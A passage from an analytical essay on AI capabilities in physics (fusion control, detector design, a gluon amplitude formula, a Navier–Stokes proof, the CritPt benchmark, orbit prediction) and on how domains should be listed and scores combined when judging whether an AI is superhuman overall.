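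| Navier–Stokes proof, 2026 | prove that equations of fluid motion can break down | thousands of AI agents | mathematicians, over about 90 years | proof-checking software and early expert reading |

### Tools for fusion and gravitational waves

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, a gas of charged particles hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. The plasma can shift within thousandths of a second, so software has to adjust the magnets. Engineers usually design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these controllers with one neural network on a tokamak in Lausanne. The network reads 92 measurements and sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

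The network learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. It trained in a simulator, where it scored well by keeping the plasma close to a target shape. It then controlled the real machine, where it held the plasma in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

No person could set the coils by hand at that speed, so the method should be compared with the engineers' own software. It mainly reduced design work and did not clearly improve control. Tracey, Michi and colleagues acknowledged in a follow-up paper, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), that the method still had significant drawbacks compared with traditional controllers. Their improved version reduced errors in the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation and learned new tasks at least three times faster. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024)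 then used reinforcement learning on a tokamak in San Diego to avoid a type of instability that can end a fusion run. They had to train a new controller because the Lausanne network fits only the sensors and coils of its own machine.

Gravitational-wave detectors look for tiny ripples in space by splitting a laser beam, sending the two halves down long arms and comparing them when they return. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025), in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a computer to search for better layouts. They simulated a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters that can represent a huge range of detectors when its settings are changed. A program then adjusted the settings step by step to make the detector more sensitive, within realistic limits on the equipment.

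In simulation, the best layouts outperformed the leading human design for a next-generation detector. They would let astronomers observe up to 50 times the volume of space, which means seeing about 3.7 times as far. Krenn and his co-authors call the algorithm superhuman. The human design was a strong comparator because specialists had worked on it for years, but both designs were simulated, so we don't know whether engineers could keep an unfamiliar arrangement of mirrors stable. The program also produces designs without explanations, so the physicists had to study the best ones to work out why they succeeded.

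Both tools needed a simulator that physicists had already written and a goal they could express as a number. Neither tool would be useful for the other's problems.

### A formula for gluons

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. To predict what happens when they collide, physicists calculate a scattering amplitude, which gives the probability of each outcome. They add up Feynman diagrams, one for each way the particles can interact. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles. Sometimes nearly all the terms cancel and leave a very short answer, which suggests that a better method exists.

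In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) studied gluon amplitudes that many physicists had presumed to be zero. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes its spin relative to its motion. These amplitudes involve one minus gluon and any number of plus gluons, and include only "tree" diagrams, which have no closed loops.

Physicists usually argue that the amplitude is zero by counting momenta. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, and every term in the amplitude must multiply that vector by another polarisation vector or by a momentum. For typical momenta, physicists can choose the polarisation vectors so that the product of any two is zero. A nonzero term would then have to multiply each of the n vectors by a momentum, but the diagrams contribute at most n − 2 momenta, so every term is zero.

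The choice of vectors fails when the momenta line up in a way the paper calls "half-collinear". This alignment can't occur with the required properties in ordinary spacetime. It needs either complex-valued momenta or a mathematical space with two dimensions of time and two of space, so no particle collider could test the result directly. Guevara and colleagues say the result's role in the wider theory is not yet understood.

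They derived a recursion, a rule that builds the amplitude for many gluons from the amplitudes for fewer. The answers soon become unwieldy, with 32 terms for six gluons. But in the region that describes one gluon decaying into all the others, the amplitude reduces to a product:

A<sub>n</sub> = ∏<sub>m=2…n−1</sub> ½ (s<sub>m,m+1</sub> + s<sub>1,2…m</sub>)

Each s is +1 or −1, depending on the gluons' momenta. Each bracketed factor is +1 or −1 if its two signs agree and 0 if they differ. For six gluons, there are only four factors to multiply, and the amplitude is zero if any of them is zero.

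According to the paper, GPT-5.2 Pro, a general language model from OpenAI, first conjectured this formula, and a newer internal OpenAI model proved it. The physicists then checked the solution by hand with the recursion and confirmed that it satisfies several identities that any correct amplitude must obey. They don't credit the models with choosing the question, finding the gap in the old argument or deriving the recursion, so they presumably did those steps themselves.

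This result shows that a general model can supply the key step in new physics theory, but it is weaker evidence that the model is better than the best theorists. Nobody gave the same problem to a rival group, and few people had looked for the formula because so many believed the amplitude was zero. OpenAI also had a stake in the result, since two of the paper's five authors work for or represent the company.

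Other theorists have since had time to examine the claim. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) repeats the standard argument that the amplitudes are zero, and notes that recent papers found non-zero amplitudes in the half-collinear case. A follow-up, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), extends the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

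### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law applied to a small parcel of fluid, and the second is the condition that the fluid can't be compressed. Engineers use these equations every day, but mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution.

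OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims a proof that blow-up can happen. Genewein and colleagues describe it more precisely as a proof for the forced equations, in which the outside force f is not zero. This still fits the prize problem, because the Clay institute's official statement allows a smooth outside force in a proof of breakdown. But it leaves open whether blow-up can happen without an outside force.

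International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI first had about 100 AI agents spend some 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then set about 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes, and they produced a proof in 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of running time for a single agent. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step.

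Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved on the day of the announcement, while International Business Times stressed that nobody had independently verified the proof. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof to be technically correct. The Lean version makes a hidden logical error unlikely, and outsiders can check it themselves because OpenAI published the code. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended problem.

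Even a correct proof must be published and undergo at least two years of scrutiny before the Clay institute will accept it for the prize, so the institute could not recognise this one before late 2028. OpenAI has said it won't claim the money.

If the proof is correct, AI reached a result that a whole profession had sought for decades, which is a more demanding standard than outperforming any single expert. But people may not have been far behind. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Their result turned out to concern the forced Euler equations, and OpenAI acknowledged that they had proved it first.

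The proof is also mathematics about equations from physics, and it doesn't predict a new measurement. No real fluid reaches infinite speed, because the equations treat matter as continuous and stop applying at the scale of molecules. Buckmaster expects that a deeper understanding of the equations would give researchers new tools, which could improve models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft wings. Those benefits depend on people learning from the proof, but James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from its 166 pages.

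### A test across eleven areas of physics

The gluon formula and the Navier–Stokes proof are successes that somebody chose to publish, so they don't show how often general models succeed in physics. Measuring that rate requires a fixed set of problems and a count of the failures. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents such a problem set, built with more than 50 physicists from 30 institutions.

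CritPt has 71 research challenges in eleven areas, from quantum computing and particle physics to fluids and biophysics. Physicists based the challenges on their own research and spent over 40 hours on each. The answers are hard to guess because they are often long formulas or numbers with many decimal places. Software grades the models' answers. The physicists published one challenge as an example and kept the answers to the other 70 secret so that models can't learn them in training. They also split the challenges into 190 smaller "checkpoints", which isolate single steps of the reasoning.

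Each model attempted every problem five times. The table gives the results for the strongest models tested. For the checkpoints, the models had to build on their own earlier answers, right or wrong.

| Model | Average score, full challenges | Challenges solved at least four times in five | Average score, checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with code and web search | 12.6% | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5 with code | 10.6% | 8.6% | 20.0% |
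| GPT-5 without tools | 5.7% | 4.3% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 0% | 8.1% |
| o3 | 1.4% | 0% | 7.4% |

Running code nearly doubled GPT-5's score. Web search added little, as the designers had intended. In the published example, a problem about detecting errors in a quantum computer, GPT-5 was right in four of five attempts with code alone and in two of five with both code and web search.

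These scores date from September 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since. They show how weak general models were at physics research shortly before the gluon result, but not what models in late 2026 can do. The company Artificial Analysis tests newer models on the same hidden problems, so later scores will be directly comparable.

Zhu and colleagues did not measure a human score on CritPt. They report only that their experts consider the challenges similar to the warm-up exercises a supervisor might give a junior graduate student. A student in the right field could therefore solve a given challenge with enough time, but probably no single physicist could solve most of the set, because the challenges come from so many specialities. A model that scored 60% might be far broader than any individual physicist, yet worse in every area than the people who wrote the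 problems. Whether it counted as superhuman would depend on which of these it was compared with.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without explaining how the protein folds. Astronomy has a famous example of the same gap. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also governs falling objects and the tides:

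F = G m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r<sup>2</sup>

Here m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns this law.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. On systems it had never seen, its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that left each planet where it was.

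The researchers then gave the network a little training on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples, because the force follows directly from the masses and distances. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

The researchers repeated the exercise on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't include the distance. As a control, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. Its predictions led the program to Newton's law in all five samples, so the test could be passed.

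Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most results were poor. Such models can recite Newton's law, but here they had to recognise without being told that the numbers were forces. This test used only five solar systems and was much smaller than the main experiment.

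Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the failure came from choices in the network's design. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word, so the network began training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which bins were close together. It therefore couldn't judge distances reliably enough to work out a force that depends on them.

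They therefore used ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get from Kepler to Newton, they also had to limit how much of the past the network could see. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt<sup>2</sup>

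where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration. A network with a long history can predict this position by continuing the curve. If it sees only the last two positions, the missing ingredient is the acceleration, which gravity determines. With this restriction, Liu and colleagues found that the network did represent Newtonian forces internally.

The reply refutes the idea that transformers can't learn Newton's law, but it supports the original warning that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee understanding, since the network that fitted ellipses also predicted well. Liu and colleagues chose the two-step limit because they already knew that Newton's mechanics needs only two positions. A scientist studying unknown physics wouldn't know that in advance. But in many physical laws the near future depends on the immediate past, so researchers could reasonably try such a limit without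 knowing the law they were looking for.

*The Observer Effect in World Models: Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics* (2026) raises a different objection, that a network may do poorly after extra training because the training damaged knowledge it already had. This could explain part of the failure but is unlikely to explain all of it, because Liu and colleagues found the faulty map of positions in the network before any extra training.

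### One model in several fields, or several tools

Each specialised tool that succeeds in a separate part of physics reflects work that people did for that problem. The fusion team had a plasma simulator, and the detector team had a simulator of laser light. A third such tool would add to the evidence that this approach works wherever physicists can build a simulator and define a score, but we would learn little from it about problems where they can do neither.

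Nobody builds a general model specifically for gluons or fluids, so its success in both is better evidence of how it would do in an untried field than the success of specialised tools. That evidence can still be weaker than it seems, because the model's successes may all depend on the same skill. The gluon and Navier–Stokes results both came from long chains of symbolic reasoning that people or software could check, so they provide little evidence about whether the model could run a laboratory.

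It is also uncertain whether one model achieved both results. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the gluon formula, an unnamed internal model proved it, and another internal system produced the Navier–Stokes proof seven months later. People chose the problems in each case, and the published accounts don't establish how many other problems the models tried and failed to solve. According to International Business Times, OpenAI's agents generated about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, across everything they attempted in the September effort, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes.

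A high CritPt score would be better evidence of breadth in physics than another celebrated result, because CritPt tests a single model in all eleven areas and counts its failures. Even a perfect score would leave much of what physicists do untested. The experimental challenges cover designing an experiment or interpreting its results, but not operating the equipment.

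## What counts as one domain, and which domains belong on the list

CritPt divides physics into eleven areas, but five or thirty would also have been reasonable. Anyone counting the domains AI has mastered has to divide up everything people do in the same way, and the total depends on how they divide it.

### Fifty-seven games or one

AI researchers have long used 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, as a standard test for programs that learn by trial and error. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the standard human benchmark in all of them. This could count as 57 successes, because the games differ. Pong needs quick reactions, while Montezuma's Revenge requires long exploration before the player scores at all, and early learning programs that were excellent at Pong scored nothing in it. But it could also count as one success, because in every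 game the program receives the same kind of screen image, uses the same joystick and gets a running score.

Agent57 also learned each game separately, so one method worked 57 times, but no single trained network could play all the games. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight meanings that researchers give to "generality", and two of them need to be distinguished here. A method can be general because people can train it for any task, or a finished system can be general because it already performs many.

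Statisticians have a formula for how much a set of overlapping measurements is worth:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of games and r is the average correlation between results in any two of them, across the programs tested. The 57 games count as 57 if results in one don't help predict results in the others (r = 0), and as one if they predict them perfectly (r = 1). A correlation of only 0.1 reduces them to about 8.6 independent games, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces them to just under two. Adding more Atari games doesn't help much, because the equivalent number of independent games can never exceed 1/r, which is two when r is 0.5.

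These correlations are only illustrations, and the true figure would depend on which programs the testers compared. But experiments could in principle use the formula to determine whether a group of domains should count as one or many, and the answer will usually lie somewhere in between.

### Dividing up protein science

Protein science is one subject with several kinds of problem. It includes design as well as work on single chains, complexes and changes of shape. Protein designers work in the opposite direction from AlphaFold. They start with the shape or function they want, look for a sequence that will produce it, then make the protein and test whether it works.

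If all this is one domain, we must count AlphaFold 2 as a success in all of it or none of it. Dividing it into four domains gives AlphaFold 2 one clear success out of four, which fits the evidence better.

But dividing only some subjects this finely would distort the result. Suppose a list has ten domains, including protein science, and a system succeeds in every branch of protein science but fails at everything else. It has mastered 10% of the list. Splitting protein science into four domains and leaving the other nine whole would raise that to four out of thirteen, or 31%. People who work on a subject know its subdivisions best, and AI researchers have worked most on the subjects where AI does well, so an informally compiled list will probably divide those subjects more finely than others.

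### Fixing the list before the results

The simplest way to avoid a biased count is to settle the list of domains before anyone knows how the systems perform. Otherwise, whoever writes it can split the domains where AI succeeded and merge the ones where it failed, perhaps without noticing.

The list also needs a stated population of tasks from which testers draw their examples. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, build this into their definition of generality:

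E<sub>G</sub>(M) = E<sub>t∼Q</sub>[f<sub>M</sub>(t)]

M is the system, t is a task, and f<sub>M</sub>(t) is M's score on t, from 0 to 1. Q gives the probability of drawing each task, and E on the right-hand side is the average over tasks drawn from Q. Without Q, the average has no fixed meaning, because a tester can raise or lower it by picking different tasks.

Dhar and his or her co-authors' own argument is partly against fixed lists.

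Dhar and colleagues imagine engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the resulting robot is useless at polo. They therefore want a diverse, representative sample of tasks for each evaluation, with no permanent core of tasks. Testers can still settle the list early by fixing the population of tasks and the sampling rule in advance, then drawing new tasks each time. CASP works roughly like this, with public rules and new proteins in each round.

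Dhar and colleagues also want tasks arranged by difficulty. Two systems can have the same average score when one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails only trivial ones, and we shouldn't expect them to perform alike on a new set of tasks.

Near-duplicate tasks should not earn separate credit. Testers can group tasks whose results rise and fall together, or give each task in such a group less weight. Either way, they need results from many systems to find the groups, and they should use earlier systems, not the one they are about to judge.

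### Every environment a computer could simulate

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing domains at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent chooses actions, and the environment responds with observations and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. A more capable agent would also keep count of the results and change its guess if the coins proved biased.

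Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the formal version:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed limit.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.
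- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

The sum covers every environment in E, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

Nobody can compute this score exactly. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier and shorter account, notes that the set contains infinitely many environments, with no upper limit on their complexity. Even a single term can't be computed exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out. To prove that a program is the shortest one that produces an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time and others run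 forever, and no general procedure can tell which is which. The tester therefore can't be sure that a shorter program still running won't eventually produce the environment.

Legg and Veness built a practical substitute by generating random programs in a tiny programming language with eight symbols and using each one as an environment. Short programs turn up more often, so they get more weight without a separate weighting step. Each program was allowed 1,000 steps per turn and discarded if it ran over. About 90% stayed within the limit. The agent's score is its average reward.

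The measure has no list of domains, but the choice of programming language, or "reference machine", similarly affects how much each environment counts, because program length depends on the language. No language is the natural choice. Legg and Veness explain that a language suited to handling lists would give more weight to environments built from lists, while one based on logical rules would favour logical puzzles. They suggest that a language resembling the real world could make each challenge as likely in the test as it is in life, but it would be far harder to develop. Choosing such a language would also mean deciding which tasks the real world contains and how common they are, so the problem of selecting domains would remain.

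*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the formula favours agents that do well in simple environments. It argues that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

### Human cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results, mainly by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each area is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. The table gives the scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

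| Area, 10 points each | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Grouping abilities by how people's scores vary together is a principled way to avoid near-duplicates, but machines' scores may not follow the same groups. In auditory processing, GPT-5 earned all four points for transcribing speech and none for judging rhythm, comparing musical notes or telling whether two made-up words rhyme. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the areas overlap, since advanced mathematics needs reasoning, and following a film needs sight, hearing and working memory. They weighted the areas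 equally to favour breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

The scale stops at the level of a proficient adult. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a system that proved the Navier–Stokes result would score no higher in that area. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit because they wanted to compare AI systems with one educated person, not with the combined expertise of all educated people. Their score can reveal a system's gaps but not how far it exceeds humans in other areas.

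*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also lists ten items, which it calls faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions and with the same tools. For each faculty, the result is the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check them. This is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. They say that good tests are still scarce for metacognition,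 attention, learning and social cognition.

Their percentiles extend above the Hendrycks scale, but only as far as the best performers in the sample. They point out that even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need more scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything humans can do. A representative group of adults is unlikely to include the world's best mathematician, so beating everyone in it would not make a system superhuman.

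The two lists draw on much of the same research but include different domains. Mathematics makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, but Burnell and colleagues don't count it as a separate faculty. Speed also makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, while Burnell and colleagues treat it as a separate measurement, partly because it depends on hardware. A very fast system with weak social skills would look better on the Hendrycks list than on the Burnell list.

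### Paid work

A third approach is to list what people do for a living. OpenAI has defined AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and applying that definition requires knowing what that work consists of.

The best-known inventory is the Occupational Information Network, which the US Department of Labor sponsors. It breaks each of several hundred occupations into short descriptions of tasks. Workers or other experts in the occupation rate each task's relevance, importance and frequency. The inventory has an advantage as a test of AI because its developers built it for career guidance and labour research and had no reason to favour tasks that machines do well.

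A list of occupations still needs adjusting before anyone can use it to count domains. Many jobs involve writing reports and answering enquiries, so a system that did only those well could be given credit in hundreds of occupations. The total also depends on whether testers count occupations, workers or wages. If testers leave out physical tasks, as they must for software without a body, they also leave out much of the economy.

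A list of domains based on existing jobs omits raising children and caring for elderly relatives, which take skill and judgement but are mostly unpaid. It also omits tasks that nobody can do yet. Before AlphaFold, for example, no employer could have hired a biochemist to predict the structure of nearly every human protein.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to making economic value the main standard, because it reduces scientific and social questions to a financial one. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly note that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent. Burnell and colleagues want both trials on real workflows and cognitive tests. They consider the trials better for deciding whether to deploy a system and for predicting its economic effects, and the cognitive tests helpful for explaining why it fails.

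### Degrees of generality

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades how widely an AI agent can operate rather than listing domains. Its scale has five levels above a zero level for systems that can't do any task, and the paper rates four systems as examples.

| Level | Range | Systems rated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one task, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
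| 2 | a set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| 3 | several domains that need different cognitive capabilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| 4 | the majority of human cognitive domains | none |
| 5 | all human cognitive tasks | none |

The lower levels are useful because they require only a judgement about how closely tasks are related. AlphaFold is not among the rated systems, but AlphaFold 2 would probably be at Level 1. AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, so it could be at Level 2 if those count as separate tasks. Level 4 and above require a full list of human cognitive domains, because nobody can identify a majority of them without one. The levels are also broad. Level 3 includes both ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it doesn't require either to be superhuman at anything.

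### Where AlphaFold and the weather models would appear

AlphaFold would score zero on the Hendrycks list. None of the tests involves predicting a protein's structure, and AlphaFold can't process the written questions. GraphCast would score zero for the same reasons. A pocket calculator might score higher than either, because 1% of the total is for quick, accurate arithmetic.

Burnell and colleagues include specialist knowledge and domain-specific problem solving, so a tester could add a protein task to their list. But ordinary adults can't do that task, so beating them would mean little. The protein task would also be only one task within one of the ten faculties.

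Legg and Hutter's formula covers tasks that no human can do, but these models would hardly affect its total either. If the shortest program for a realistic protein problem were 1,000 bits long, the formula would give that problem a weight of about 10<sup>−301</sup>. Occupational lists come closest to covering the models' work, since they include biochemists and meteorologists, but each model performs only part of one job.

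The origin of human abilities could be a reason to distrust lists based on them. Evolution gave people the abilities that helped their ancestors survive, and there is no obvious reason why a general measure of intelligence should include exactly those. Legg and Hutter say that intelligence may result from capacities that humans lack. Burnell and colleagues themselves expect AI systems to develop capabilities that don't fit their list, and they note that some already have them, such as perceiving the world through lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

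Burnell and colleagues reply that human ability is still the key reference point, because a system with all of people's cognitive capabilities would be a historic milestone with countless uses. Hendrycks and colleagues add that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues also expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the faculties they list would be unable to do some things most people can, although they say researchers have yet to establish how each faculty affects performance in real work.

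Leaving humans out doesn't make a list neutral either. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite universal intelligence as a definition that is presented as purely technical but depends on values its authors have not examined. The choice of reference machine supports their point, because it determines which problems count most and can't be made on mathematical grounds alone.

The reply is strong but incomplete as a guide to whether a system is superhuman overall. "Superhuman" implies a comparison with people, and a system that can't do what ordinary adults do has an obvious gap, so the list has to include human abilities. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence refers to domains of interest, and people are interested in many things they can't do unaided, including predicting protein structures and next week's weather. The list should therefore include such tasks too, with the best existing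 method as the comparator. AlphaFold's success would then count as one entry on a long list.

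## How many domains must be passed: averages, majorities and weakest domains

Most systems will beat people in some domains and lose in others, so even with a complete list of domains, deciding whether a system is superhuman overall requires a rule for combining the results. Two people who agree on every score can reach opposite verdicts because they use different rules.

### One profile under five rules

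Suppose an AI system is scored in ten domains, on a scale where the best human in each domain scores 1 and a score of 3 means three times as good. The system scores 3 in five domains, 1.1 in three and 0.2 in two.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Superhuman overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (5 × 3 + 3 × 1.1 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 | 1.87 | yes |
| Geometric mean | (3<sup>5</sup> × 1.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.2<sup>2</sup>)<sup>1/10</sup> | 1.29 | yes |
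| Harmonic mean | 10 / (5/3 + 3/1.1 + 2/0.2) | 0.69 | no |
| Share of domains passed | domains with a score above 1 | 8 in 10 | depends on the share required |
| Minimum | lowest score | 0.2 | no |

The three means and the minimum belong to one family of formulas:

M<sub>p</sub> = ((x<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + x<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

Here x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> are the scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. The lower p is, the more the lowest scores affect the result. Choosing p therefore means deciding how much a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another.

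All the means need scores that measure how much better one performer is than another. Speed and error rates are easy to compare this way, but few people could interpret a claim that a legal brief is three times as good as the best lawyer's. Calculating the share of domains passed requires only knowing who won in each domain.

### Which rule suits which use

The arithmetic mean suits work whose results add up. If a company sells ten unrelated products of equal value and the scores measure output, the system produces 18.7 units and the best human produces 10. But one huge score can hide failure everywhere else. A machine that scored 1,000 at arithmetic and zero in the other nine domains would average 100.

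The geometric mean is better than the arithmetic mean for comparing ratios. Suppose a machine is three times as good as a person in one domain and a third as good in another. If the person's score is set to 1 in each domain, the machine's arithmetic mean is 1.67. But the person also averages 1.67 if the machine's score is set to 1 instead, so which one seems better depends on the baseline. The geometric mean is 1 with either baseline.

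The harmonic mean fits a job whose parts must all be done in sequence. Suppose the job has ten stages, the scores are speeds, and the best human needs a day for each stage. The invented system finishes its five best stages in 1.7 days and the next three in 2.7, but needs ten days for the last two. It takes 14.4 days in total, against the human's ten. Even unlimited speed in its five best stages would only reduce this to 12.7 days. Doubling its speed in the two worst stages would reduce it to 9.4 days, making the system faster than the human.

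If each customer needs only one domain, the share of domains passed is the right measure of how many kinds of customer a system could serve. The share ignores the size of each win or loss. If the three scores of 1.1 slipped to 0.95, the share would fall from eight in ten to five in ten, while the arithmetic mean would fall only from 1.87 to about 1.83.

The lowest domain score is the appropriate measure when any single failure ruins the whole, or when an opponent can choose where to attack, as KataGo's adversaries did. A system's highest score may matter more for judging how much harm it could do. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. The AI would not need to be good at unrelated tasks, such as writing obituaries, to be useful to that attacker.

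### Weak links in the economy

Some economists think that most real work resembles the ten-stage job. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which every task is essential. If all tasks are equally important, their formula for total output is the same as M<sub>p</sub>, with

p = (σ − 1) / σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are "weak links", so any one task would limit total output even if output in every other task were unlimited.

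A σ of 0.5 gives the harmonic mean. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their baseline, which makes p about −2.3. If the invented system's ten scores were the outputs of ten tasks, its overall result at that baseline would be 0.39. A firm could raise this by moving effort from strong tasks to weak ones, but in the same model the best allocation gives 0.84, which is still below the human's 1.

Jones and Tonetti base their choice of σ on estimates of how easily businesses can replace labour with capital. They also note that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. This makes sense if extra computing is worth little without more of everything else.

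Their history of automation also suggests that automating many tasks has mattered more than excelling at a few. They estimate that US productivity would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

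In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, simulated incomes become infinite around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links.

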